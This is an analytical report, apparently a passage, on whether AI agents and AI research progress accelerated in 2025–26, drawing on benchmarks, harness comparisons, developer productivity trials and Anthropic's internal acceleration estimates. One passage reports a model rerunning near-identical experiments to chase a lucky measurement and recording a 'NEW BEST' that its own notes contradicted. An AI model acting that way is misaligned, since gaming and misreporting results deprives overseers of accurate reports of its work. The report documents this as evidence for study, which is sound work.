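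If this was a break, it came in spring 2026, several months after the one programmers described. Its date also does not match a model release neatly. The institute tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had finished before.

### Whether agents became more consistent

An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time might always succeed at four-fifths of its tasks, or it might have an 80 per cent chance at each. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that the first agent can't do, but have to check everything the second one produces. Benchmarks that run each task once can't distinguish the two.

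Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times on each task. They used GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests such as refunds. Their measure of consistent outcomes is

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

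where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails counts as 1, a task that succeeds four times out of five counts as 0.36, and one that succeeds three times counts as 0.04. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail on purpose, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

Consistency did not rise as fast as average success. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and every model still produced inconsistent outcomes. Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. The agents got better at judging how likely they were to be right, and recent models broke fewer of τ-bench's rules, such as checking a customer's identity. The 15 models include GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, but Rabanser and colleagues describe no sudden improvement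 with either.

This counts against the idea that agents became dependable that winter, but less strongly than it seems. The formula treats an agent that fails a task every time as perfectly consistent. If its successor completes the task in four runs out of five, consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although most users would say the agent had started to work. The study also leaves out programming, where people usually review an agent's changes before using them. Rabanser and colleagues think such checks explain why coding assistants spread widely despite being unreliable. An agent that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right can help a programmer a great deal, but it may still be unfit to issue refunds unsupervised.

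Repeated runs of METR's tasks mostly end the same way, so agents may also behave more consistently on software work. But the tasks vary so much in length that many are far too easy or too hard for any given model, and that alone would give many repeated runs the same result.

### The same model in different harnesses

All these comparisons treat a score as a property of the model, but part of it belongs to the harness. The clearest evidence from the winter itself comes from CORE-Bench. The Princeton researchers had tested every model in a standard harness called CORE-Agent, until Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. They checked his result and compared several Claude models in both harnesses, before correcting the grading:

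| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Whether Anthropic's November model, Opus 4.5, did better or worse than Opus 4.1 on this test depended on the harness, the software around the model. Opus 4.5 scored nine points lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but about 36 points higher in Claude Code. The leaderboard's page, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists a score of 33 per cent in a third harness. The researchers don't know why the scores differ so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

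This result fits Fowler's claim that the important event was Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code gave no such advantage on METR's tasks. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a simple loop, where the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. When METR resampled the results at random, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were equally good. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's usual harness in only 14.5 per cent of samples. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

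The two findings are compatible if CORE-Agent was a poor match for the newer models and Claude Code was merely adequate. In that case, Claude Code added little to Opus 4.5, and a user with any sensible harness would have had most of the benefit. However, METR's agents worked alone, whereas people generally use Claude Code interactively, so the comparison leaves out any ways Claude Code makes that collaboration easier.

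A more elaborate harness can also produce a jump in scores without a new model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 alone, but by early December, according to ARC Prize, a system that used it to refine answers had reached 54 per cent. That gain was as large as the one from Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.2 on GDPval, and it put Gemini 3 Pro slightly above the score that GPT-5.2 later achieved alone.

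The gap was wider still in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher for using fewer actions relative to a human baseline. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games because extra actions lower the score.

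The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in this harness, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard one.

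OpenAI had already argued that discarding the reasoning forced a model to work out each game afresh on every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but its products use these settings, so that score is probably closer to what its customers experience. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies or dates.

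Comparing scores from different harnesses can make progress look more sudden than it was. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that only the older model's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a larger jump than on any of the four tests in the winter of 2025–26.

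## Trials and output studies of real software work

Benchmark scores leave out much of what programmers do with an agent, such as explaining the job, checking the result and persuading a colleague to accept it. Researchers have measured the whole process by timing developers with and without AI, and by counting what they produce. If agents improved abruptly in November 2025, developers should have saved more time soon afterwards and probably produced more. The results conflict on whether this happened, partly because few studies can compare one month with the next.

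### Timing developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that gives a baseline from before the supposed break. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Allowing AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer. The developers had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

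Skilled people can evidently misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their work, so programmers' accounts from that winter call for caution. But this kind of error could create the false appearance of a sudden improvement only if programmers began overestimating their agents much more in December than in October. Many also described whole jobs that agents could now finish, which is easier to judge than time saved.

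Other developers had already gained from AI before 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers were assigned the same complex task. AI features cut the time they spent on it by about 21 per cent, though the confidence interval was wide. METR's developers worked instead on mature projects they knew well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

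| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The original developers seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it, but only ten of them returned, and both of the later confidence intervals include zero. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The returning developers' result is a large improvement on METR's first trial but no improvement on Google's 21 per cent.

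The later estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did told METR that they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. If this developer had one such job and ten two-hour jobs on which AI made no difference, AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45 per cent. Holding back the long job would reduce the measured saving to zero.

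METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Other participants ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so their recorded times are unreliable. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but says its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of 6 per cent and gets about 20 per cent under deliberately high assumptions about the missing tasks and people.

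This bias could also have kept the measured speedup flat even if the true speedup had jumped. If agents had suddenly improved in November, developers would have held back more of the tasks on which AI had just become most useful. METR's estimates are also averages over the whole period since August, so they can't show whether developers sped up in a particular month.

### Whether maintainers would accept agents' code

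An agent can write code that passes a project's automated tests but that its maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 per cent. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68 per cent, so a raw rate of 34 per cent becomes an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

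The adjusted approval rates were about 24 percentage points lower than the scores from automated tests. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged. The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to criticism, so METR doesn't claim that they couldn't write acceptable code. The best models of early 2025 already passed the tests on 40 to 52 per cent of the benchmark's problems, which made the slowdown in METR's first trial surprising. METR thinks the gap between test scores and approval rates makes that slowdown a little less surprising.

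Approval rates also rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. On one of the three projects, approval rates rose faster than test scores. METR therefore considers the evidence for a slower trend weak.

*Are LLM merge rates not getting better?*, an outside reanalysis, examined whether approval rates were rising at all. METR's comparison of Anthropic's models suggests that approval rates rose unevenly, with a large increase from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hardly any from there to Opus 4. Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, up from 51, but maintainers rejected many of its repairs for poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more problems than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code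 quality. With 95 problems per model, though, a raw approval rate of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a plateau between two models could easily be chance.

The step from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 shows that agents can become more useful without much change in a benchmark score. The same could have happened in November 2025, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by less than five points but programmers reported a transformation. METR's study can't test this because its newest model is Sonnet 4.5, released that September.

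### One company's attempt to double its output

The most detailed monthly record comes from a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set engineers the target of using AI to double their monthly accepted pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

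To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used an AI tool. They then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed constant over those months. If a new user goes from 20 pull requests to 26 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect is an 18 per cent increase (1.3 ÷ 1.1). The comparison removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as the holidays or the target itself.

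Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026 the total gain was 46 per cent on the researchers' preferred estimate. In a less strict version of the analysis, output was 1.51 times its old level after three months of use, only 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. Most developers started in the wave that followed the target. For someone who started in July 2025, the rise between the sixth and ninth months came between January and April 2026. More experience with AI or the models released that winter could explain this rise.

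He and colleagues tried to separate the two by estimating a step in output from the first full month after each release. For comparison, they also estimated a step in August 2025, a month when none of the models they were studying came out. Converted into percentages, the results are:

| Step | First month | Change in output | After allowing for the time of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented release | August 2025 | −21% | not given |
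| Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | −12% | −3% |
| Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | −19% | −11% |
| Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | +85% | +52% |

Taken literally, the estimates would mean that Opus 4.5 cut developers' output by a fifth and Opus 4.6 nearly doubled it. He et al. reject both conclusions because an invented release showed as large an effect as most of the real ones. Everyone at the company got access to each new model at about the same time, while AI use was already rising steeply, so the effect of any one release is hard to isolate. Spending on Claude Code grew about twentyfold between July and April, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The usage records also don't show which model each developer used.

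The company's records do show one change near the supposed break: the share of pull requests it labels as AI-written climbed from almost nothing to about 90 per cent, most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5. This resembles Karpathy's account of how his own work changed, but the number of pull requests per developer didn't come close to doubling until April. Developers seem to have handed over most of their coding some months before the full increase in output.

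With AI, the company's output rose by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. Developers on old and new projects would therefore have had good reason to disagree about whether agents worked.

### Commits, releases and a rise after Opus 4.5

The clearest sign of a change in November comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many potential controls from the same year were probably using AI privately. Developers who used code-completion tools made about 40 per cent more commits. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180 per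 cent. Finished releases rose by only 30 per cent.

The increases for Claude Code users, 21 to 30 weeks after they started, shrink at every stage between writing code and releasing it:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 981% |
| Files changed | 288% |
| Commits | 199% |
| Pull requests | 146% |
| Projects worked on | 49% |
| Releases | 29% |

Demirer and colleagues then looked only at people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their extra commits declined and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Because the group is fixed, newcomers can't explain the rise. Demirer and colleagues also doubt that practice explains it, because people who started using GitHub's code-completion tool early in 2022 showed no later increase while the tool's underlying model stayed the same.

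This is good evidence for the sharp-break reading, and better than GitHub-wide commit totals, which rise whenever more people sign up. The measurements end on 22 December, mostly before the Christmas holiday, but they cover only four weeks with Opus 4.5. In the same study, developers who adopted Docker or a paid GitHub subscription, neither of which is an AI tool, also showed a burst of activity that took about five weeks to fade. Excitement about a new model could cause a similar burst. The price cut that came with Opus 4.5 may also explain part of the rise, because the same people could afford to use the best model more.

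Demirer and colleagues cite similar evidence from Suproteem Sarkar and Luke Melas-Kyriazi, who found that Cursor users sent its agent 44 per cent more messages per week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with the increase mostly in complex tasks. Usage doesn't directly measure what the agent can do, but people who start giving it harder work probably find that it can do some of it.

The negative estimate for Opus 4.5 at the company He and colleagues studied only weakly contradicts this. December has fewer working days, and adjusting for the season nearly halves the estimated fall. Demirer and colleagues account for the season better by comparing each week with the same week a year earlier. Their early adopters were enthusiasts who probably tried the new model at once, whereas He and colleagues found that the company's staff took up each release over several months.

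Across all of GitHub, the monthly numbers of accepted pull requests and new projects rose roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then began rising faster around early 2025, when coding agents first became widely available. The number of new iPhone apps followed a similar pattern. It was between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before growth sped up and reached about 100,000 in April 2026, growing faster in 2026 than in 2025. The number of new Chrome extensions had already begun to increase in 2024. These series suggest that output grew faster when agents arrived and sped up again as they improved, without a single turning point at the end of 2025.

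Earlier estimates of AI's effect on output were far smaller. Daniotti (2025) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. Differences in method must explain some of the gap, because Daniotti measured the effect of AI-written functions in general, while Demirer and colleagues followed people who had chosen to adopt a particular tool.

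### Why output can lag behind ability or run ahead of it

Writing code is only one stage of producing software, and people still do much of the work at the later stages. Demirer and colleagues describe how an increase at one stage carries over to the next with this formula:

growth at next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1 ÷ ρ)

A is the factor by which output grows at the earlier stage, and θ is how heavily the next stage depends on it. The value of ρ depends on how easily extra material can make up for a shortage of human effort. From the data on code-completion tools, they estimate θ at about 0.75 and ρ at about −3, which means that extra material is a poor substitute. If human effort at the later stages stays the same, the formula gives:

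| Growth in code written | Growth one stage later | Growth two stages later |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.43× | 1.25× |
| 4× | 1.56× | 1.31× |
| Unlimited | 1.59× | 1.32× |

If a new model suddenly let developers write four times as much code as they did by hand, up from twice as much with the previous model, output two stages later would rise by less than 5 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A smooth record of releases is therefore weak evidence against a jump in coding ability. The formula is a simplification, and agents increased files, commits and pull requests by more than it predicts, probably because they also help with the later stages.

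Review was the main obstacle at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Interviewed in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says that some bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI is still bad at them.

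Demand can also limit output, at least if output means only software that people use. Developers published many more iPhone apps, Android apps and Chrome extensions, but the total use of each month's new releases didn't increase. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Either the additional apps are worse, or people haven't found them. A large improvement in agents could therefore have little effect on what customers download.

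Output can also rise without any improvement in the agents. Developers rewarded for pull requests may split the same work into smaller ones. He and colleagues checked for this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Output changed little when the company announced the target, and developers who never adopted AI faced the same target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the extra lines may partly reflect AI's wordier code, and none of these checks measures how much the additional code is worth.

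Looser checking also increases the amount of accepted work a company records, even if its agents are no better than before. The share of the company's pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses many defects and maintenance problems.

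### How to separate a better model from wider use

Suppose a company's output rises from 100 to 143 over the winter. A new model could have added 10 per cent and wider use 30 per cent, or the model 30 and wider use 10. More months of data from the same company wouldn't help much to separate the two effects, because both changes happened together. He and his colleagues doubt that even a log of which model each developer used would be enough, since people switched to each new model while they were also learning to use agents more.

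A randomised trial could measure the model's share of any improvement by comparing an old model with a new one, whereas METR's trials compared AI with no AI. Developers would submit their tasks as before and be randomly assigned a model, such as Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. The harness, price and usage limits would be the same for both models, and nobody would know which one they had. Developers would have much less reason to refuse to take part or to hold back their best tasks, because they could always use an agent. The researchers would record the time until a maintainer accepted the work, including the maintainer's own time.

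A trial comparing two models could show that one is better, but not that the improvement was unusually large. To show that, it would also need earlier and later models, such as Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, so that researchers could compare the improvement in November with the ones before and after it. The trial would have to be large, because METR's second trial had more than 800 tasks and the interval for its new developers was still 24 percentage points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many tasks.

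Measuring the effect of wider use requires keeping the model fixed while changing the amount of use. A company could give agents to randomly chosen teams at different dates without upgrading the model in between. He et al. recommend staggered introductions like this, or comparisons between companies, to separate the effect of accumulated use from that of the model's ability. METR is considering trials that assign AI access by developer instead of by task. This would reduce the problem of withheld tasks but make it even harder to recruit people who refuse to work without AI.

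Researchers could still run the model comparison for the winter of 2025–26, as long as the companies keep the old models available. They can no longer randomise who started using agents that December, so they can only estimate the effect of wider use at the time from records like those of He and colleagues.

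## Developers' internal measurements and AI's part in its own development

Some people say AI progress broke from its earlier trend in 2026 because AI sped up AI research. Amodei made this claim about the summer of 2026. If it is true, the trend up to 2025 is a poor guide to later years, even if nothing unusual happened in November 2025, because each better model helps its makers finish the next one sooner. Outsiders find the claim hard to test because the research happens inside a few companies, and some of the most relevant figures are for models those companies haven't released. Much of the published evidence concerns Anthropic.

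### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduces a test for acceleration. The company keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. AECI scores aren't comparable with those of the public index. Anthropic takes only the models that raised its own best score, fits separate straight lines to the periods before and after a chosen breakpoint, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress didn't change, and 2 means it doubled.

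Anthropic tried the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and found that growth was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after it as before. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6.

The ratio varies this much because it depends on how long one model's gain is assumed to have taken. Mythos Preview came more than four months after Opus 4.5 but only two months after Opus 4.6. If every earlier model lay exactly on the old line, the ratio would be

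slope ratio = 1 + points above the old line ÷ (old slope × years since the breakpoint)

Anthropic gave the numbers for this calculation in its system card for Opus 4.7, which it released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. A line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above it, which is within the normal scatter. The formula then gives these ratios:

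| Breakpoint | If Mythos Preview is the latest model | If Opus 4.7 is the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The results differ somewhat from Anthropic's because real scores don't lie exactly on a line and the two system cards fit slightly different lines. But Mythos Preview clearly accounts for most of the bend. Over two months, even Opus 4.7's single point is enough to suggest that progress sped up by 40 per cent.

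Later models can show whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend. If its successors stay 5.8 points above the old trend line, the ratio measured from Opus 4.5 would fall to about 1.4 after a year. If the trend has steepened, the ratio would stay roughly the same.

Anthropic checked its result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since few are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

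Individual tests of research skill show different trends. In one, each model must make code for training a language model run faster. Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic reports speed-ups of 17 times for Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview. The speed-up doubled about every 75 days up to Opus 4.5, doubled again in about 70 days with Opus 4.6, and then grew at a rate of one doubling every 100 days. Progress on this test therefore did not accelerate with Mythos Preview. On a test of writing a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, the pass rate fell from 69 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 66 per cent for Opus 4.6, then rose to 77 per cent for Mythos Preview.

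### Why Mythos Preview was above the line

Todd thinks the best explanations for the jump are chance, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large training run. A single model changes the best estimate of a trend very little, and Anthropic had been behind its competitors on the public index. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, and found that it was roughly on the industry's trend. His comparison reuses Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't an independent measurement, but it supports the idea that the company was partly catching up.

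Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as big and came from a large training run. A company can bring several months of progress forward by spending much more on one model, but it can't increase its spending by the same factor every time. Opus 4.7 belongs to the cheaper class of model and is close to the old trend line, which fits this explanation well.

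Todd also considers that agents may be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors. An agent with these skills could move from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting months without much further improvement, and the acceleration would continue. A reader objected that junior programmers who can finish a several-week job alone aren't necessarily ready to run a project that lasts years.

The remaining explanation is that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to cause the jump. Todd doubts this because the models they had at the time were too weak. Anthropic doubts it too. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped them much. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence but has kept the details secret. It also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself,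 and found that some of these contributions were smaller than people had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

Anthropic also gives examples of poor research judgement. In one, after optimising a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one such result as a "NEW BEST" although its own notes listed a slower typical time.

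The slope up to Mythos Preview can't show how much that model speeds up research, because any speedup can only appear in later models. Opus 4.7 can't show this clearly either, because Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges, and Alphabet says AI generates half of the new code at Google. But an engineer may have chosen the problem, specified the solution and checked the result, so these shares are a better measure of how much code AI writes than of how much it contributes to research.

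Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks is a more useful measure. It rose from 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which is about a ninefold increase in the odds of success. Two data points don't show whether the gain came suddenly, and nobody outside the company has audited the figures.

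Anthropic also asks its staff how much more productive AI makes them. The estimates for Opus 4.5 come from Hjalmar Wijk's reading of its system card, which wunan reposted.

| Model | Date | Reported productivity, compared with no AI | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | median 2×, mean over 3× | wunan |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | median 2×, mean 2.5× | Todd |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | geometric mean about 4× | Anthropic |
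| Mythos 5 | mid-2026 | about 6× | The Indian Express |
| Best internal model | October 2026 | about 12× | The Indian Express |

The reported gains didn't rise between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although METR's time horizon more than doubled between the two models. The gains then rose sharply after February 2026. However, the surveys covered different groups, and the one for Opus 4.5 was of heavy AI users, who could be expected to report larger gains than their colleagues.

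It is also unclear what people mean when they say that AI makes them four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes the claim literally, to mean that Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. He considers this very unlikely. Todd reports that Greenblatt puts the true gain in labour productivity at around 1.6 times.

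Some of the difference may arise because speed and value are different measures. If an agent takes ten minutes to make a chart that would take a person a day, the person has saved a day only if the chart was worth a day's work. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers about speed and value separately in a survey. METR's *Featured Research* gives a median reported gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times among 349 people, but says there are reasons to doubt that even this gain is so large. One reason is METR's first trial, in which developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

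In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

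The survey on Mythos Preview had similar weaknesses. Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. With only 18 answers, the result would change considerably if two or three people changed their minds.

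### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours a week writing code and 24 on everything else. An agent that makes coding eight times as fast cuts the 16 hours to 2, so the same work takes 26 hours instead of 40. In a 40-hour week, the researcher then gets about 1.5 times as much done (40 ÷ 26). Even if coding took no time, the researcher would get only about 1.7 times as much done.

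The company's progress speeds up less than its researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster coding doesn't give them more of it. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity makes AI progress about 20% faster. So in this example, making coding eight times as fast speeds up progress by less than 20%.

Anthropic expects an even weaker effect. It estimates that the reported fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by less than a factor of two, and that it would take a gain roughly ten times as large to double the pace. A simple way to compare the two estimates is

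progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

where a smaller ε means that productivity matters less. Todd's figures imply an ε of about 0.39, and Anthropic's imply about 0.19.

| Researchers' productivity | Speed of progress with ε = 0.39 | Speed of progress with ε = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 4× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 12× | 2.6× | 1.6× |
| 40× | 4.2× | 2.0× |

Even if the staff's latest estimate of a 12-fold gain were accurate, AI could have either raised the pace of progress by 60 per cent or more than doubled it.

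Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that the increase in code points to a larger gain for each researcher. He calculates that if a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. His argument is based on the amount of code, not the speed of writing it. The researcher in the example codes eight times as fast but produces only 1.5 times as much code, because the rest of the job still takes 24 hours. To merge eight times as much, researchers must put far more code into each project, and the extra code is presumably worth something to them. How much it is worth depends on whether the code is as good as before, which Anthropic's own caveat gives reason to doubt. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

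### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later studied Anthropic from the inside and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

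The main measurement is again a ratio of slopes on Anthropic's index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

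This is much better evidence of a slope change than the April ratios, because it covers a year and includes models that came after Mythos Preview. A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate would put Anthropic almost eleven months ahead of its old trend. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead, so a single jump at that model explains at most about half of the lead.

The case depends on models that the public can't use, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the internal models are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5.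 The comparison is fair only if METR dated old and new models in the same way, since the company usually uses a model internally for weeks before releasing it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the baseline does include the seven slow months before Sonnet 4.5. The 1.4 ratio is the better guide to whether AI as a whole sped up, and it is close to the modest acceleration in the public index.

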